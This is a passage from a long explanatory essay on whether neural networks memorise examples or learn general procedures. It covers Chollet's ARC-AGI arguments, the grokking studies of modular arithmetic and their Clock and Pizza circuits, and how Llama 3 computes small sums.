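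Chollet also points to models' sensitivity to wording. If a model understood a request, he argues, it wouldn't matter whether the prompt used "rewrite" or "rephrase". This sensitivity is some evidence that prompts locate programs imprecisely, but it is little evidence about how general those programs are. A model could have a general procedure and still fail to find it when the wording changes.

### Programs built at run time

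Since 2024 Chollet has had to account for models that adapt while they work on a task. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (October 2024), Knoop and Chollet argued that deep learning alone would not be enough for Chollet's test. Earlier that year, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would be relying on overlap between those puzzles and the test.

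Two months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better on the test than its predecessors. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet still described ordinary language models as a "repository of vector programs", but he thought o3 could also recombine stored programs into new ones. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of written steps, with each chain serving as a program in ordinary language.

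Chollet calls this broader change *test-time adaptation*. The model changes its own state to suit an unfamiliar task, as The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* explains. Some systems go further and adjust their weights for each puzzle, as the leading competition entries did, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet said that the older approach of large-scale pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

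It is hard to tell how much of this adaptation is new and how much depends on stored examples. ARC Prize concluded at the end of 2025 that reasoning models had some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but that their performance was still "tied to model knowledge". It had noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

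ARC Prize built the next version of the test from simple video games that come without instructions. When this version launched in March 2026, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that models had more knowledge than people but a "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time", and he blamed "the entire paradigm". Some failures fit his description. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models mistook new games for familiar ones and often saw what an action did without working out the rule behind it.

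By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing what Chollet had said models were bad at. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Chollet could still be right that the weights mostly hold narrow programs. But a model that works out the rules of new games must have a method for doing so, which must come largely from its training. That method is either a general procedure for building programs or a collection of narrow procedures that together cover a very wide range of games. ARC Prize is now preparing a test of whether models can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

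### Predictions of the three views

Tests that alter the rules of a task need careful interpretation, because a network can learn a general procedure for adding in base 10 that does not work in base 9. The general-procedure view predicts success in base 9 only if the procedure takes the base as a variable, or if the model can combine steps it knows into a new procedure. The table gives each view's predictions without accounting for the run-time search that reasoning models add.

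| Test | Retrieval view | General-procedure view | Narrow-procedures view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Accurate near stored examples, worse further away | Accurate for the whole class, including longer or larger cases | Accurate within the range of each rule, with failures at the edges |
| Altered rules | Large drop, often with the answer to the familiar version | Small drop if the method can take the new rule as an input | Small drop if a stored program is close to the new rule, otherwise large |
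| New tasks in a prompt | Success if the training text contained similar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks from a few examples | Success if the prompt leads to a suitable program or blend |
| Parts inside the network | Memories of particular examples or groups of them | A shared circuit whose removal harms every case of the task | Many small circuits, each needed for only some cases |

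## How a small network goes from memorised sums to a general method

The best-documented case of a network changing how it answers began by accident at OpenAI, where a team was training small networks on clock arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, one team member went on holiday and forgot to stop a run. The network had already fitted its training examples but was failing on new ones. When the team next checked, the network was getting the new ones right as well.

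Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported this delay between memorising and generalising, and named it after Robert Heinlein's verb for understanding something completely. Their most extreme example was division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours), with half of the possible pairs used for training. The network was almost perfect on the training pairs within 1,000 steps. On the held-out pairs it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures such a delay as the time taken to generalise divided by the time taken to fit the training data, which here is about 1,000.

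The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 41 comes before 42. It had to infer the relations between numbers from the equations alone. Power and colleagues tried twelve operations. On one of them, x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised its training examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. In networks that had learned modular addition, a plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a ring. The ring suggested that the network had a method, but it did not show what the method was.

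### A table would have failed the test

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed the inner workings of a smaller network trained to add on the 113-hour clock. They trained it on a random 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network was a single-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. It read two numbers and an equals sign and gave a probability for each of the 113 answers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

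The network fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

A lookup table of the training sums could not have reached that score. With guesses for the rest, it would be right on about 31 per cent of all pairs. A table that also used the fact that a + b = b + a would lack a sum of two different numbers only if training had left out both orders, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This table would score about 51 per cent on all pairs and about 30 per cent on the held-out ones.

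Some networks pass through a stage like the second table. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network to add on a 23-hour clock. Once it had memorised its training pairs, it also got the same pairs right in reverse order, but it failed on every pair that it had not seen in either order. It got the reversed pairs right because it starts by adding the vectors for the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish 5 + 4 from 4 + 5.

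A shortage of room can't explain why the 113-hour network stopped relying on stored sums. Going by its dimensions, it has about 227,000 weights for 3,830 answers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how much random information small transformers can store and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate the network could hold about 178,000 bits, roughly twice what the complete table of sums needs. Song and Ye also found that some networks with ample room to memorise their training set learned the general solution straight away.

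### Adding angles instead of numbers

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's method uses angles. It works like turning a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turning the pointer by a marks and then by b marks leaves it at the mark for a + b. If the total passes 113, the pointer has gone round once and continues from the start, so wrapping around needs no separate step.

The network uses several dials. On the dial with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves the pointer k marks instead of one, so the pointer for the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which give the pointer's horizontal and vertical position.

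The network first looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in a table with one row of values for each of the 113 numbers. The table plays the same part as the grid of single-digit sums in Levesque's Book B, since each row is used in every sum that includes its number.

The second step combines the four values with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

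sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has the position of the pointer for the sum. In the last step it compares this position with that of every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is a score for c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the two pointers coincide, which happens only when c is the correct answer. The network adds up the scores from all its dials and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

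A clock with 7 hours is small enough to work through by hand. There 5 + 4 gives 2. With k = 1, each hour is 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give

cosine of the sum: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine of the sum: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

This is the position of hour 2, at 102.9 degrees. The table shows each candidate's score on this dial, on a second dial with k = 2, and on both together.

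| Candidate c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one dial, the right answer already scores highest, but only 0.38 above the next-highest answers, 1 and 3. With two dials, the gap is 1.6. The network makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a gap of 0.38 makes the right answer about one and a half times as likely as the next most likely answer, while a gap of 1.6 makes it about five times as likely. The network could also widen the gap by scaling up all the scores, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

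On the 113-hour clock the marks are so close together that a single dial scores the right answer less than 0.002 above the best wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 hours scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The dial with k = 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. Both dials give high scores to answers that are wrong by 16 hours, but a third dial, with k = 52, lowers their total. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

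### How the parts carry out the method

A network can easily look up the cosines and sines and make the final comparison, because both steps need only fixed weights and addition. The middle step is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this in its attention heads, which multiply the information they bring in by the amount of attention. In two of the four heads, the attention to the first number was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Multiplying this by the looked-up cosines and sines gives the products that the identities need. The other two heads mainly made the looked-up values larger.

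The neurons also form products. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², and any function that bends in a similar way does roughly the same. The fixed function in these neurons, which turns negative inputs into zero, bends in this way. He and colleagues tested the idea on their 23-hour network by replacing this function after training. The network still answered every sum correctly when they used squaring instead, but accuracy fell to 4 per cent, about what guessing would give, when they used a function that does not bend.

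He and colleagues also worked out how the neurons combine. Each neuron in their network responds to one frequency, and its output contains the right score plus two unwanted waves. The unwanted waves depend on the neuron's phase, meaning where its wave starts. In a large network the phases are spread evenly round the circle, so when the network adds up the neurons, the unwanted waves cancel and the right scores reinforce each other. They compare this to a majority vote. In their calculation, the sum has a high peak at x + y and false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y.

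Which frequencies a network uses depends on chance. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of waves, and in the analysis by He and colleagues, the wave that starts out large and well aligned between input and output grows fastest until it dominates. This fits the results of Nanda and colleagues, who repeated their training run from four other random starting points and found that each network used the same method with its own three or four frequencies.

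### The evidence for the method

A network could get every sum right by more than one method, so its test score doesn't establish which one it uses. To identify the method, Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights, activations and individual neurons, and ran ablations.

The weights have a structure that is hard to explain otherwise. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves of 56 different frequencies, and a list without a pattern contains all of them in similar amounts. In the weights that turn each number into a vector, only six frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Attention and neuron activity also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed.

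The network's activity matched the identities. The weights from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55 per cent. Each pattern gives a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, which should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) if the network adds angles. For all ten, the predicted wave explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variation in this sum. Nanda and colleagues then tried to reproduce the network's final scores from the formula alone. There are 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, over 1.4 million in total, and the formula, with five adjustable numbers, explained 95 per cent of their variation.

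Most neurons also fitted the account. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to one of the five frequencies, and each of these fed only into the cosine and sine patterns of that frequency. The remaining 79 fitted less well.

The experimenters used ablations to test whether the network depends on these parts. They measured the damage by the *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 0 if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and 4.7 if it spreads the probability evenly over 113 answers. The trained network had a loss of 0.00000024. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than an even spread, while keeping only those patterns cut it to half the trained network's loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, but removing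 any of the other 51 did no harm. Replacing the scores with the five-number formula cut the loss to about a fifth of the trained network's.

The network improves when part of it is replaced with a formula, which suggests that the formula captures what the network computes and that the remainder is mostly noise. If the formula only roughly described some different method, the replacement should have destroyed information and raised the loss.

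### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues used two quantities to measure how much of it was present in copies of the network saved throughout training. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the general method develops. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Stored answers should still work without them, because they are spread over all the frequencies, so the excluded loss rises when the network comes to rely on the general method for the training pairs too.

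Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. The loss on the training pairs and the excluded loss both fell, while the restricted loss and the loss on held-out pairs stayed high. The network was answering the training sums without the five frequencies.

Circuit formation lasted from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. During this period, the network remained right on the training pairs and wrong on most others. Meanwhile, the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank as the network shifted from stored answers to the general method.

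During cleanup, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the held-out loss suddenly dropped. This jump in accuracy was the last stage of a gradual change. The network had already learned the general method by then, but leftover memorised answers spoiled its results on unseen pairs until weight decay removed them.

Weight decay favours the general method because that method can reach the same training loss with smaller weights than memorising 3,830 answers requires. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation never switched from memorising to the general method.

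The restricted loss could improve even in a network that was itself no better than a table. Keeping only the waves in a + b amounts to averaging the scores of all pairs with the same sum and then discarding most frequencies. The same averaging turned the table of 3,830 sums into a perfect adder. The excluded loss doesn't have this problem, because removing a few waves from a table leaves most of its stored answers intact. The rise in excluded loss and the final accuracy of the unfiltered network are therefore better evidence for the three phases.

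Later work suggests that the general method starts to form even earlier. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks without attention to do sums on a 97-hour clock. When a network had just memorised its training pairs, it got almost none of the held-out ones right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves, keeping only the neuron's frequency and phases, and the rebuilt network got a substantial share right. In an extreme case, 30 per cent of the training answers were wrong and the network never learned to generalise. It scored 0.4 per cent, while its rebuilt version scored 95.8 per cent. Swaroop concludes that grokking "sharpens" a method that the network encodes while it memorises.

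This experiment has the same weakness as the restricted loss, because the rebuilding supplies the general form of the method. Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights and it did not produce the result, so the frequencies and phases do come from training. But a network that scores 0.4 per cent is not yet using them to add.

Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, concludes that the change to a general method takes place in one circuit spread across the whole network, which changes how it encodes the numbers, and that the work does not pass from one part to another. Yang studied twelve transformers trained on 47-hour clock arithmetic, replacing the activity of their parts with averages in every possible combination. Geva and colleagues' picture of feed-forward layers as memories suggests that the neurons would hold the stored sums and attention would take over when the network generalised.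 At the memorisation stage, however, attention contributed more than the neurons to the answers on training pairs in all twelve networks. When the networks began to generalise, the initial number vectors, the attention heads and the neurons all became more useful on unseen pairs.

### What follows for the retrieval view

This network is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks only store and blend examples. It answers thousands of sums that were not in its training data, and ablations show that these answers depend on the same small set of waves for every sum. Retrieving similar examples would also help little, because the input symbols carry no information about which numbers are close. For example, 60 + 52 and 1 + 111 both give 112 but share no symbols. The network has to learn the ring of numbers before it can treat the two sums as alike.

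Quanta Magazine describes a University of Maryland experiment in which some of the training answers contained random errors. The network first memorised all the answers, including the wrong ones. After it grokked, it gave correct answers even to the questions it had been trained to answer wrongly, whereas a lookup table would have kept returning the errors.

Domingos's formula is compatible with all of this, but here its measure of similarity would have to group pairs of numbers by their sum, which it could do only because training had given the network the circular arrangement. If this counts as retrieval, the retrieval includes the rule for addition.

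The result fits the general-procedure view better than the narrow-procedures view. Each of the five dials covers every pair of numbers, and the network adds up their scores for every sum. No group of neurons handles only small numbers, for example. But the method is general only for addition on a 113-hour clock. The network has no symbol for a 114th hour and cannot add on a clock of any other size. When Nanda and colleagues changed the number of hours, they trained a new network. The held-out pairs were also chosen at random from the same 12,769 pairs, so the test included no numbers outside the range seen in training, whereas a test of long addition would.

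Other small networks have learned versions of the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities in a network that receives the numbers as pictures and draws the answer. Some networks use a related method called the pizza algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as versions of a single, more abstract procedure.

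Extending these findings to ChatGPT is a much larger step. The task has one exact rule and a short list of possible inputs, and the network went through the same 3,830 examples 40,000 times. No single rule accounts for all ordinary text. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that today's networks perform. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that their analysis of one small circuit took a lot of manual work. Their two measures of progress also relied on knowing the five frequencies the network ended up using, and the researchers had no general way to predict when a network would start to generalise.

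## When training yields a table and when it yields a method

Small networks of the same design can learn either a table or a method, depending mainly on how many of the possible cases they see in training, how strong the weight decay is and how long training lasts.

### Data, weight decay and time

The number of training examples has the clearest effect on whether and when a network generalises. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning addition on a 97-hour clock generalise only after a long delay when they train on 20 per cent of the sums, and without that delay when they train on larger shares. With too few examples, they may not generalise at all.

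Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured this with a small transformer of 11,856 weights. The network had to give the last digit of a × b + c × d for four single digits, a task with 10,000 possible inputs. Ootani trained it ten times on each amount of data, with different random choices each time, and counted a run as a success if the network got at least 70 per cent of the held-out cases right. With about 800 examples, none of the ten runs succeeded. With 2,000, four did, and with 3,000, all ten did. The network was therefore large enough to learn the task, but 800 examples were too few.

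The threshold depended more on the number of possible answers than on the form of the calculation. When the network had to give the remainder after division by 8 instead of the last digit, all ten runs succeeded with 2,000 examples. Changing the calculation to (a + b) × (c + d) made almost no difference.

Raising the weight decay increased the share of successful runs from 20 to 90 per cent, but raising it further reduced the share to zero, presumably because a heavy penalty on large weights stops the network from fitting even its training examples. Chance also affects whether a run succeeds. Ootani repeated runs on a different number of processor threads, which changes only how the computer rounds its arithmetic. This reversed the outcome of 49 of the 300 runs, although the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a setting matters.

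The delay before a network generalises grows steeply as training examples become scarcer, and it also depends on the task. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic modulo 97, the delay is about 3.5 times as long for multiplication as for addition, and attributes the difference to the larger weights needed to memorise a multiplication table.

Small networks can skip the memorising stage, which Song and Ye explain as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long networks take to memorise random labels and found that it depends on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 epochs for data that would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for data that would fill half. A small network memorises so slowly that it finds the general method first, while a large one usually memorises first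 and generalises later.

### Why more data favours the general method

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the effect of data. A network that gets every training answer right can still reduce its loss by scaling up its scores, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights this requires. The paper calls a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores from small weights. If two circuits in a network both fit the training examples, further training strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

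A general circuit needs the same resources however many examples there are, because it already gives the right answer to each new one. A memorising circuit needs more as the examples increase, because it has to store every sum. Suppose, for illustration, that the general circuit takes 1,000 units and each stored sum takes one. Memorising 500 sums then takes fewer units than the general circuit, but memorising 3,000 takes more. The number of sums at which the two circuits need the same resources is the *critical dataset size*. Above it, a network first memorises, because that is quicker to learn, and then shifts to the general circuit.

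Varma and colleagues measured how large a network's weights must be to reach a given score in experiments with the 113-hour clock. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights as the number of examples grew. Networks that used the angle method needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general method. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had generalised, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They named this *ungrokking*. The subset contained no errors and no new task, and the general method still worked on it. Only the relative cost of the two circuits had changed. The accuracy that remained depended on the size of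 the subset and hardly at all on the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay of any strength favours the cheaper circuit. (Ootani's runs, in which the strength mattered a lot, lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so they show what a network learns in a limited time and not where it eventually settles.)

When the training set is near the critical size, the memorising and generalising circuits can balance. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on sums they had not seen. Another stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before it reached 100 per cent.

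But the critical size depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70 per cent accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the threshold "an oversimplified concept" for this reason. Their theory also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent on its own also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. The theory does not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

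Varma and colleagues don't expect such a sharp switch in language models. The switch requires one efficient general solution, one inefficient memorising solution and nothing in between. Predicting ordinary text takes many circuits, which vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they are learned. The circuits in between would be the small rules of the narrow-procedures view.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

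A network can store examples and learn a general method at the same time. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained large networks on modular arithmetic with up to 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. The networks formed the structure of the general method internally, but their outputs didn't show it because they also had to reproduce the wrong answers. Keeping only the relevant waves brought accuracy on new cases close to 100 per cent. As with the table of 3,830 sums, this filtering supplies part of the rule, so the result is better evidence that the structure exists than that the network uses it.

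Many real tasks need both a rule and stored exceptions. English turns "jump" into "jumped" by rule, but "went" has to be memorised. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this mixture mathematically. Each input x is a list of random numbers. For most training examples, a hidden list of weights w determines the label:

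y = sign(w · x)

The label is +1 if the weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. For the remaining share of examples, ε, which are the "facts", a coin flip decides the label. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner has to give the rule's label for new inputs and the coin-flip label for the facts.

A learner that only computes a weighted sum can't both learn the rule and memorize the facts well. If it found the hidden weights exactly, it would get only about half of the facts right, and fitting the facts better makes it follow the rule less closely. A kernel machine, which compares each new input with stored examples, can do both because its measure of similarity can combine two parts. One part grows in proportion to the overlap between two inputs and represents the rule. The other is large only when two inputs are almost identical, so it can store a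 fact with little effect on other answers.

With the right balance of the two, the kernel machine recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any machine of its type that uses the same squared-error measure. When 10 per cent of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples for each number in the input, it gets 20.8 per cent of new inputs wrong, against 20.1 per cent for the best possible method. Both errors are high because the data are scarce. With plenty of data, the kernel machine falls behind, because four times as many examples halve its error but cut the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match the faster rate and still store the facts.

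They also tested real networks on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 cars with random labels. After training a four-layer network, they refitted its last step with different penalties on large weights. The version that was best at telling new cats from dogs still gave every car its stored label. With untrained features, the best version got many of the car labels wrong. This test is easier than the mathematical one because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the exceptions don't interfere with learning the rule.

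Farné and colleagues' kernel machine memorises examples and also applies a rule to new inputs. They therefore reject the old view that a model generalises only once it stops memorising, and their result complicates Domingos's argument. Evidence that a language model has stored some passages word for word is thus no evidence that it lacks general procedures.

### Whether networks converge on one method

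Networks that generalise may not all use the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and Liu call the Clock. Others used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

Both methods place the numbers around a dial, but the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers' marks instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 0 + 4, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 all give 4, and their halfway points all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the dial like slices of pizza. To get the answer, the network only has to find the line nearest to the halfway point.

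The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, where all the lines meet. Yet the answers are 8 and 10. On a 59-hour dial, no two marks are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c show the difference:

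Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a dial. Networks compensate by using several dials, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another. In one Pizza network, a single dial gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

The design of the network affects which method it learns. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention heads do easily, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, with a sharp boundary between the two. Many networks learned neither method cleanly. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones,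 arranged their numbers in clear circles. Zhong and colleagues did not work out what the others were doing.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* unites the Clock and the Pizza under a more abstract procedure that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

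A clock with 59 or 113 hours has no such factors, because both numbers are prime. But a neuron that follows a wave is active for numbers near the wave's peaks, and these numbers approximate one of the lists. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and the network gives the highest score to the number that fits them all.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. On a 113-hour clock, four frequencies picked at random have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. On a 12,769-hour clock, eight are enough. The networks in the study followed this logarithmic pattern over a wide range of clock sizes. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable number vectors are an unexplained exception and use nearly every available frequency.

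Earlier studies of networks that multiply on a clock had found waves of all frequencies, rather than a sparse set like the five in the addition network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the numbers were in the wrong order for the analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on the 113-hour clock, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents.

On a 7-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3, starting with exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 5 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 5 and 4, which gives 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so exponent 9 gives the same result as exponent 3, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which is also 6 on this clock.

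When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their exponents, only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons followed mainly one frequency each. In the ordinary order, none did. The network appears to convert multiplication into addition and then use the Clock. About 80 per cent of runs with different random choices showed the same pattern. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activity, so it is weaker than the ablations that support the addition result. Nguyen doesn't claim this is the only possible method.

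The waves can also vary in shape. In Swaroop's networks without attention, the weights from the numbers to the neurons switched between one positive and one negative value, forming square waves instead of smooth ones. With 128 neurons, networks built by hand were 80 per cent accurate with square waves and 75 per cent accurate with smooth ones. The phases still added up as the angle method requires, so the networks were using the same method with waves of a different shape. Ootani's tiny network did not arrange its digits in a circle, even in runs that generalised.

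### What this means for claims about large models

These disagreements are mostly about which general method a network uses, so they don't support the view that networks which pass the held-out test only look up answers. But even for one of the simplest tasks researchers could choose, it is risky to describe how "transformers add" based on one network, because two networks with perfect scores can use different methods. The difference can matter, since a Pizza network is least certain about pairs that a Clock network handles as easily as any other.

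The multiplication result suggests that a large model may use a clear procedure even when researchers look inside and don't find one. A standard tool didn't reveal the network's structure until the numbers were put in the right order. A mathematician can work out that order for modular multiplication, but nobody knows the equivalent for most of what a language model does.

Whether two networks use the same method also depends on how closely one looks. The Clock and the Pizza differ in their individual steps but count as the same method in the Chinese Remainder account. Two research groups could therefore agree on every measurement of a language model and still describe it differently, one as using a single method and the other as using several. With small networks, researchers can repeat the training many times and count how often each method appears. That is far too expensive for a leading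 language model, and a circuit found in one model may be absent from the next.

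## How large language models add numbers

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, not from a fixed list of sums like the small networks trained on the 113-hour clock. The same weights also handle spelling, history and computer code. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research groups looked inside such models while they did small sums. One group found many separate rules, a second found a version of the small networks' angle method, and the third found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

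### Rules that each favour some answers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their most detailed results come from the smaller Llama, which they gave bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Llama 3 receives each number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. The smaller Llama got 97 per cent of the additions and 96 per cent of the subtractions right.

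The researchers looked for the circuit by replacing the activity of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. Few attention heads mattered. In the first layer, neurons add information about each number separately. One is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy the information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model build up the answer.

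To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues ablated every part of the model outside it and measured the score of the right answer, on a scale where 0 is the result of ablating everything and 1 is the result of the intact model. The circuit reached 0.96, which is the source of the claim that it explains 96 per cent of the model's arithmetic. The researchers used only problems that the model got right, so the figure is little evidence about the model's mistakes. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for a high score.

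Nikankin and colleagues then treated these neurons as key-value memories and plotted each one's activity for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. Some neurons were active when a number or the answer fell within a certain range, others when it left a certain remainder after division or had a certain digit in a certain place, and a few when the two numbers were equal. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

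For 226 − 68, a neuron in layer 24 is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. A rough estimate of the difference is enough to activate it. The table shows how a few such rules can single out 158, simplified so that each rule adds one point. The first rule is that of the layer 24 neuron, and the other two are examples of types that the researchers found.

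| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

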